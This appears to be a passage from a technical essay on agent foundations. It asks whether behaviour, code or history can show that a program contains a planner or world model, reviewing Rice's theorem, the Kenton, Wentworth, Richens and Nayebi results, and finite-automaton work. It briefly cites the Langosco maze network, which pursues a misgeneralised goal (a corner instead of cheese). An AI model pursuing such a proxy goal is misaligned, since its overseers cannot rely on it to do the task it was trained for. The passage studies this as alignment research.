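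By this standard, even the searcher isn't an agent. If "left" came to mean "right" in the maze, the searcher would print the same moves as before. It would adapt if we gave it a description of what each move does as an additional input, but a bigger lookup table could do the same. There are 24 ways to assign four moves to four directions, so a table with about 120 billion entries would cover every assignment for mazes up to five by five. Once we settle which inputs describe how the world works, adapting to them is part of a program's behaviour, and Rice's theorem applies to it. The definition goes beyond behaviour only because it includes how the program was created.

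Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies every decision and goal in a system, but under strong assumptions. Every agent must respond optimally to every change, must always choose the same policy when several are equally good, and must be able to influence its own goal through its decisions. Only agents' decisions may adapt for the sake of consequences. Experimenters must be able to make each part of the world depend on its causes in any way they like. The theorem therefore shows how to find ideal agents in a system that contains them, but not that everything that adapts contains a planner. The procedure also fails when two agents share a goal. For example, it treats a robot and the human it assists as a single agent.

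The result depends on which variables we include, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If we leave out a decision, the procedure may label its effects as decisions instead. In one common training method, an "actor" chooses actions on the advice of a "critic", which predicts the reward. A detailed diagram of this system shows two agents, an actor whose goal is to follow the advice and a critic whose goal is to predict accurately. A coarser diagram shows one agent whose goal is the reward.

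What a program counts as trying to do can also depend on its history. Suppose a system recommends articles to maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user. If people trained the model on earlier clicks, the model and the recommendations would have been different if recommendations changed users' opinions differently. Kenton and colleagues say that such a system influences opinions in a goal-directed way. If the model came from a source that doesn't depend on how opinions change, the influence isn't goal-directed, even if the finished code is the same.

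The goal of the process that created a program may not be the goal that best describes the program. In the experiment by Langosco and colleagues, training rewarded the network for reaching the cheese. If the cheese had been elsewhere during training, the network would have learned a different policy, so the training process was directed at the cheese. The trained network, however, went to the corner. Its behaviour in a few new mazes is a better guide to where it will go next than the fact that its history includes an agent.

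### Bottle caps, hearts and Swampman

In a 2018 post, *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, the AI researcher Daniel Filan criticised definitions on which a system optimises something if there would be much less of it without the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle far more reliably than no cap or a cap with a hole, but it is just a rigid object that some optimiser designed for this purpose. Filan couldn't earn money without a liver, but the liver isn't optimising Filan's bank balance. Filan concluded that a better definition should involve the internal details of the algorithm a system runs.

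One could also conclude that a definition of goal-directed behaviour should involve history. A bottle cap is there because it keeps water in, and livers are there because they help with digestion and survival, not because of their effect on anyone's bank balance. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a similar definition of function, in which the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

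Wright's definition is too broad. In a counterexample by Christopher Boorse, a hose springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist who would have repaired it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, but releasing gas isn't its function. Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory requires a history of copying. Roughly, an item's proper function is whatever its ancestors did that explains why they were copied. The leak has no ancestors, so it has no proper function.

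A historical theory can explain how something has a function it fails to perform. A heart that can't pump is still supposed to pump, because of what earlier hearts did. Similarly, we can say that the network of Langosco and colleagues is supposed to find cheese and malfunctions when it runs to an empty corner. A definition based only on present behaviour has more difficulty calling this a malfunction, because it would assign the network a different goal.

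The standard objection comes from a thought experiment that Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning destroys Davidson's body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. This *Swampman* walks to Davidson's house, appears to recognise his friends, and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman doesn't recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and that its words mean nothing. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, because Swampman works exactly as Davidson did. On a historical theory of function, Swampman's heart doesn't even have the function of pumping blood.

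Millikan accepted such consequences, and had already written that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs or intentions. In Millikan's view, the theory explains what functions are in the actual world, much as chemistry explains what water is, and it needn't agree with our intuitions about imaginary cases.

Swampman is less of a problem for Garrabrant's conjecture than for a purely historical theory. If random coin tosses happened to spell out the searcher's code, the program would have no agent in its past, but it would itself contain agent-like architecture, which also satisfies the conjecture. A lookup table produced by accident would be an exception, because it would have no such architecture inside it or in its history, and possibly none in whatever brought it to our attention. The conjecture can therefore hold only in the form Garrabrant also suggests, in which agent-like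 architecture is present with very high probability.

### Does Rice's theorem still apply?

Two copies of the same program can have different causal histories, so a definition that includes causal history picks out a set of pairs, each made up of a program and a history. Rice's theorem is about sets of programs and doesn't directly apply to sets of such pairs.

History can also be easier to inspect than behaviour. Suppose we have a complete record of how somebody made a table, including every step of every program that ran. The record is finite, so an algorithm can check any condition that refers only to the recorded steps, such as whether some program numbered squares outwards from the exit and used the numbers to fill in the table. It doesn't have to work out which parts of the code could run, because the record shows which parts did. No such record exists for the wasp, and even where one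 does exist, we would still have to define search. A record of the matrix program running would raise the same doubts as its code.

The definition by Kenton and colleagues depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, so a record of what did happen isn't enough to apply it. Suppose a program G makes tables for buildings. It receives a description of a building and its controls, n symbols long, and runs machine M on input w for n steps. If M has halted by then, G works out a table that suits the building. Otherwise it ignores the description and prints a fixed table. G always finishes, but it adapts to some buildings if and only if M halts on w. Therefore no algorithm can decide in general whether a creation process would adapt. If we need to consider only a fixed list of alternatives, and there is a time limit, we can find out by rerunning the process on each one.

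If the record shows no agent, the program might still have a searcher's architecture, which no algorithm can recognise in arbitrary code. If the record does show an agent, that may mean very little, because a person also wrote the program that prints "none" for every maze. To exclude such programs, we have to require that the agent's knowledge of the task explains the program's success, which means we also have to determine whether the program succeeds.

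Above all, a historical definition leaves open whether one class of programs has both a functional and a syntactic specification. If one copy of the maze table belongs to the class and an identical copy doesn't, neither behaviour nor code determines membership.

We could define a property of programs alone by asking which are very likely to have an agent in their history. This requires assumptions about how often planners, selection and chance produce each program. If the probability depends only on behaviour, having a high probability is again a semantic property, and Rice's theorem applies unless the property is trivial. If it also depends on the code, for example because long tables are less likely to arise than short programs, two programs with the same behaviour can be classified differently. For the table with 100 rows, the probability would also depend on how common planners are compared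 with blind selection, which nobody can find out by studying the table.

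## What has been proved about internal structure from behaviour?

A program's performance might show what is inside it even if its history doesn't. A short program that succeeds in a great variety of environments can't have stored all the right actions, so it must produce some of them another way. The agent structure problem is to turn this intuition into a theorem.

### The hoped-for theorem

In the version Wentworth set out in 2022, the theorem would show that a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small range of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. The probability would approach 1 as the system becomes larger or optimises more strongly.

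Wentworth defines a search process as a part of the system that receives a problem or goal, returns a plan or solution, and otherwise has no contact with the rest. The term doesn't refer to trying out actions one by one. The world model is also a separate part, and the rest of the system can use it only in certain ways. Random noise, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the model, doesn't count as contact. Even the maze searcher may not meet this standard, because it writes its numbers on the same grid that serves as its map. Wentworth would not accept a proof that assumes an environment without hidden states, because the framework has to fit the real world.

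*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* adds a representation of the agent's values as a third part and sketches how a theorem might work. We let a large class of policies act in a large class of environments for t steps, and keep only those that perform nearly as well as the ideal. Some lookup tables will survive, so we also discard every program above a certain length. If there are ten possible observations at each step, a table needs 10ᵗ rows to cover every sequence of t observations, while a program that computes its actions may not need to grow at all. The length limit must be high enough to allow at least one real agent, or nothing that performs well will remain.

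The hope is for a formula that gives the minimum degree of agent structure a program must have, based on its length, running time and performance. This minimum should approach its highest value as programs run longer and the performance filter gets stricter. Nobody has defined "degree of agent structure", so Altair does not call this a conjecture yet. The post lists other results that people might prove instead, including "Agent structure is formally undecidable."

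The self-referential argument about a searcher's structure implies that outcome for arbitrary code, under the same assumption. But the hoped-for theorem could be true even if no algorithm could recognise agent structure.

The matrix program is a more serious obstacle. It solves every maze and is about as short as the searcher, so it passes both filters. We would have to either count its matrix multiplication as search or exclude it with a filter for running time, since it does far more arithmetic than the searcher.

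The alignment researcher Alex Flint raised a related objection to Wentworth's version, that a system can mix modelling and planning without performing any worse. An agent might first work out what the world is probably like and then search for a good plan. Flint described a program that instead starts with an arbitrary plan and improves it repeatedly, using a fresh sample of possible world models each time. In a partly explored maze, for example, it could draw random maps, keep those that agree with what it has seen, adjust its plan to suit them, and discard the maps. It never stores a best map or a probability for each map, yet it should eventually arrive at the same plan as the first agent.

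So good performance alone doesn't guarantee that a program keeps modelling and planning separate. Flint's program generally needs more computation, however, and Flint thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient programs must separate the two. None of the theorems below proves this, because none takes computing time into account.

### Why one goal is not enough

The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, is the best-known attempt to infer a model from successful control. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that it shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the entropy of its environment must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model of the environment, but it may choose the same action in every state. If going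 north is always best, for example, a policy of always going north would count as a model of the environment.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* repairs the theorem for regulators that have enough information to reconstruct the system they regulate. If such a regulator is optimal and doesn't randomise unnecessarily, it behaves as if it first reconstructs the system and then chooses its output based on that reconstruction. The regulator need not actually reconstruct the system, so the theorem establishes only equivalent behaviour.

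The *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976, comes closer to a result about structure. If a controller must completely cancel a regular disturbance, such as a steady vibration, and still do so after small changes in the system it controls, then it must contain a part that can generate the same disturbance. The classic result covers only linear systems and perfect cancellation. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes it as a formal version, for linear control, of the idea that regulation requires a model.

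*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) shows that learning which policy is optimal for a single goal gives an observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. The result assumes that the observer initially treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely, and that the reward depends only on the state and differs between at least two states. An optimal policy here chooses its action from the current state alone and collects as much reward as possible.

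The proof uses a symmetry between policies. For any two policies, swapping the effects of their actions wherever they choose differently turns every environment in which the first is best into one in which the second is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equally large share of the possible environments. Ties are negligible and there are mⁿ policies, so learning which one is best leaves a fraction 1/mⁿ of the possible environments.

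With 100 states and four actions, this comes to 200 bits, which is little information about an environment with 39,600 independent transition probabilities. It is also exactly the space needed to record one action for each state. An optimal policy that takes the same action everywhere also gives the observer 200 bits. The information comes from knowing that the policy is optimal, and the program itself may be trivial, so Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form of any internal world model.

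### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove much more by considering agents that can pursue many goals. Their agent receives a goal and the history so far, and outputs an action. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the current state and never randomises.

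A simple goal is to bring about some state or action now, at the next step or eventually. The agent may have to achieve several of these in order, and the number in the sequence is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also include alternative sequences, any one of which is enough. Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They show that anyone who can query such an agent can approximate the environment's transition probabilities.

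Suppose a robot at an icy junction tries to turn left, and ends up in the left corridor with probability p = 0.7. To find p without watching the robot move, we give it a goal with two alternatives:

- start with action A, then try the left turn ten times in total and succeed at most k times;
- start with action B, then try the left turn ten times in total and succeed more than k times.

The robot has to commit with its first action. It can always get back to the junction eventually, so only the ice determines how many of its turns succeed. The probability of at most six successes is 35%, and the probability of at most seven is 62%. A perfect agent therefore starts with B when k is 6 or less and with A when k is 7 or more. Dividing the switching point, 7, by the number of attempts gives 0.7.

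Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, because a robot with p = 0.72 would also switch at 7. With N attempts, which correspond to a goal of depth 2N + 1, the error is at most

√(p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ))).

For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the estimate of 0.7 is off by at most 0.015. Even if the agent is only guaranteed to achieve a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.046. We can make the error as small as we like by using deeper goals, provided the agent maintains its relative success rate on them. The procedure uses only the agent's first action for each k, so nobody has to run the thousand attempts.

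The error bound is less informative for rare transitions. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the bound for N = 1,000 and δ = 0.1 is also about 0.001, so the agent need not represent whether the transition ever happens.

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes may not need to know any transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove this with an environment where all actions have the same effects. Every choice is optimal for the next step, whatever the probabilities are, so an observer cannot infer them from the agent's choices.

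They also tested a simplified procedure on simulated agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about them. Still, the average error fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents with goals based on ten attempts to 0.031 for the most experienced agents with goals based on 600 attempts. For the least experienced agents, using 600 attempts reduced the error only to 0.155, presumably because their own knowledge was poor. The experiment shows that the extraction works on imperfect agents. It does not show that agents built without a world model acquire one, because these agents had explicit world models and planned with them.

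The theorem shows that someone can calculate an environment's transition probabilities from the answers of an agent that is competent at many goals. This is what "containing a world model" means here. Any two programs that give the same answers contain the same world model, so containing one is a semantic property. A lookup table with the right action for every goal and history also has this property.

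The extraction also combines the answers to thousands of goals, so a program that handles one goal at a time might never have the whole model in its working memory. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning.

### Agents that randomise or can't see the state

An agent might avoid committing itself by tossing a coin between the two alternatives. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that this makes the estimate less accurate but does not prevent it, provided δ is below one half. A coin toss always gets at least half the best possible success rate, so if δ were one half or more, the agent could answer every question at random. For an agent that may randomise, the estimate is based on the point where it begins to favour action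 A. With p = 0.7, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the error bound rises from 0.015 to 0.020.

The result holds even if the agent can't see the state. This is strange, because it covers an environment in which all states look identical. Cifuentes explains that the test goals have no deadline, so only the agent's first action requires any knowledge. After that, the agent can wander at random and will eventually reach the junction and turn left often enough, without noticing that it has done so. The theorem might be false if there were a penalty for taking too long.

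The test goals also require little planning. A program can do as well as possible on all of them by storing p for each transition, calculating which alternative is more likely to succeed, taking the corresponding first action, and then acting at random. This program contains an explicit world model but never searches for a route, so success on these goals can't imply a search process.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals, so that the agent chooses between r successful turns in a row and s unsuccessful ones in a row, counting only its attempts at that turn. The probabilities are pʳ and (1 − p)ˢ. If p is 0.3 and s is 1,000, a perfect agent prefers the successful turns when r is at most 296 and the unsuccessful ones when r is at least 297, so p must lie between about 0.2998 and 0.3004.

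This is more precise than the original method, but each alternative has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵⁵. Nobody could check by experiment whether an agent is good at such a task. We could see which alternative it chooses, but we could judge the choice only if we already knew p. The assumption of competence is therefore strong, even though it refers only to behaviour.

### Doing well on average

Nayebi replaces the guarantee for every goal with an average. An agent's *regret* on a goal is the fraction of the best possible success rate that it fails to achieve. Suppose two alternatives have success rates of 75% and 25%, and the agent chooses the worse one with probability w. It succeeds with probability 0.75 − 0.5w, so its regret is 0.5w/0.75, or two thirds of w. If its regret is 0.01, it chooses the worse one 1.5% of the time.

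Regret reveals less when the alternatives are almost equally good, because mistakes then cost little. But as the number of attempts n grows, a shrinking share of the possible values of k gives such close choices. Let γ be how far from 50% the success rates must be for a choice to count as clear, and let r be the regret averaged over all transitions and all values of k. Nayebi proves that the average error in the estimated transition probabilities is at most

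t/√n + r/c + O(1/n),

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). The last term stands for a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For γ = 0.25, t is √3 and c is 2/3. With n = 10,000 and r = 0.01, the bound is 0.017 + 0.015, or about 0.03, if we ignore the remainder.

Whether an average error of 0.03 is small depends on the number of states. The probabilities of all possible next states add up to 1, so in an environment with 100 states they average 0.01. Guessing zero for every transition would therefore give an average error of 0.01, which is lower than the bound. More attempts don't solve this, because the term r/c stays the same. An agent could also be badly wrong about a few transitions and still have a low average regret. In large environments, the average regret therefore has to be tiny for the theorem to imply that the agent knows much about the world.

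Nayebi uses an example to show that even a perfect transition model doesn't determine what would have happened after a different action. In one world, a coin toss determines the next state whatever the agent does. In another, the agent can accept the result of the toss or reverse it. Each action leads to each state half the time in both worlds, so the transition probabilities are the same. But if the agent accepts heads, reversing the toss would have changed the next state only in the second world.

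When the agent can't see the state, Nayebi asks it to bet on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Suppose two junctions look identical, but turning left leads to a view of the exit with probability 0.9 at one and 0.1 at the other. A robot whose memory is in the same state at both junctions must bet the same way at both, so its regret, averaged over the two, is at least 0.44. A robot with a lower average regret must therefore have different memory states at the two junctions.

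This result constrains the internal structure of every program with the behaviour in question. It extends what minimal automata show about necessary states to uncertain predictions and imperfect agents. Neither result specifies how a program must distinguish the situations, so a lookup table can also satisfy the constraint.

Bets at even odds show only whether the agent thinks an event is more likely than not. We can find out how likely the agent thinks the event is by offering it a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery, and varying the lottery's known chance of winning. With 100 lotteries and an average regret of 0.001, the root-mean-square error in the estimated probabilities is at most 0.045. These estimates concern future observations, so the theorem doesn't require the agent to know about differences between states that it could never observe.

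Nayebi also derives "informational modularity", which means that if the bets fall into several groups, an agent with low regret must remember the distinctions that matter for each group. It may still store them all in one tangled memory, so this does not imply modules in Wentworth's sense. Another corollary concerns two agents whose regret on the same bets approaches zero. If neither remembers more than it needs for the clear bets, their memories are the same up to a relabelling of states, on the histories that the bets cover. The condition on memory is essential, since a program can always store extra information without changing its behaviour.

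### Loops in finite automata

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, a paper from Dovetail's fellowship, proves a theorem that starts with an assumption about structure, namely that every policy is a finite automaton. The automaton reads a description of the goal, the starting state and the history so far, and its final internal state determines the action.

The environments form a series in which each contains the one before it, and the set of goals may grow with them. A policy's performance is the sum of its success probabilities over all goals and starting states. The post calls one policy more robust than another if its sum grows faster along the series in the long run.

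A lookup table in this framework has finitely many rows and a default action for everything else. Eventually, the table covers none of the new tasks, and from then on it gains no more than a policy that always takes the default action. So a policy more robust than every constant policy can't be a lookup table, and there must be at least two actions that it chooses on infinitely many inputs each.

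An automaton has finitely many states, so it must repeat some of them to process arbitrarily long inputs. Each of the two actions must therefore belong to a state that lies on a loop or comes after one. One loop can be enough, although according to the post there must be two distinct loops. For example, an automaton can alternate between a "left" state and a "right" state with each symbol it reads.

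The converse is also true if every string of symbols counts as an input. Suppose two reachable states have different actions, and each lies on or after a reachable loop. Repeating the loops any number of times gives infinitely many inputs for each action. An algorithm can check this condition by following the arrows from the starting state, finding the loops, and listing the actions of all states on or after them. It accepts the automaton if the list contains at least two different actions.

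A finite automaton chooses each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs exactly when it meets this condition on loops. This answers the strictest version of Garrabrant's question positively, with a test that always gives the correct answer. The result is small, because a finite machine can treat infinitely many inputs alike only by using loops, so the condition does little more than restate the behaviour.

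The class is also far too broad to contain only agents. It includes the automaton that alternates between left and right, whose actions don't depend on its goal. The condition on loops is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Even a robust policy need not plan. In large mazes without loops, an automaton that follows the left wall needs only a few internal states and does much better than one that always takes the same action. The post describes its result as a long way from what we would need to call a policy an agent.

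The post suggests extending the theorem to Turing machines, and a similar result already holds for automata with a stack as additional memory. For arbitrary programs, however, no algorithm could check the behavioural condition. A program built like U can go left on inputs of even length and right on inputs of odd length, unless the input is long enough for it to detect that M has halted. In that case it goes left. It therefore chooses both actions infinitely often if and only if M never halts. A theorem could still show that such behaviour requires loops, but no checkable condition on code could hold for exactly the programs that behave this way.

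### Looking inside trained networks

None of these theorems proves that an agent that performs well must use a search process, so evidence of planning has to come from examining the internals of particular systems. According to Richens and colleagues, researchers usually look for a world model in a neural network by using a probe to find the internal activity that represents some feature of the environment, then altering that activity and checking whether the network acts as if the environment had changed. Unlike the extraction procedure, this method requires access to the network's internals, and researchers usually have to decide in advance which features to look for. But it can detect knowledge in an agent that plans too badly to reach its goals.

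Richens and colleagues warn that the reasoning may be circular. They argue that requiring a network to respond consistently to such changes already assumes that it has a causal model of the world. But an experiment can also fail to find consistent responses, as happened when Arghal and colleagues tested a language model in mazes.

Richens and colleagues cite *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* (Bush and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that networks trained without an explicit world model may learn to plan. That evidence comes from examining a particular network, so another network with the same behaviour could still work differently.
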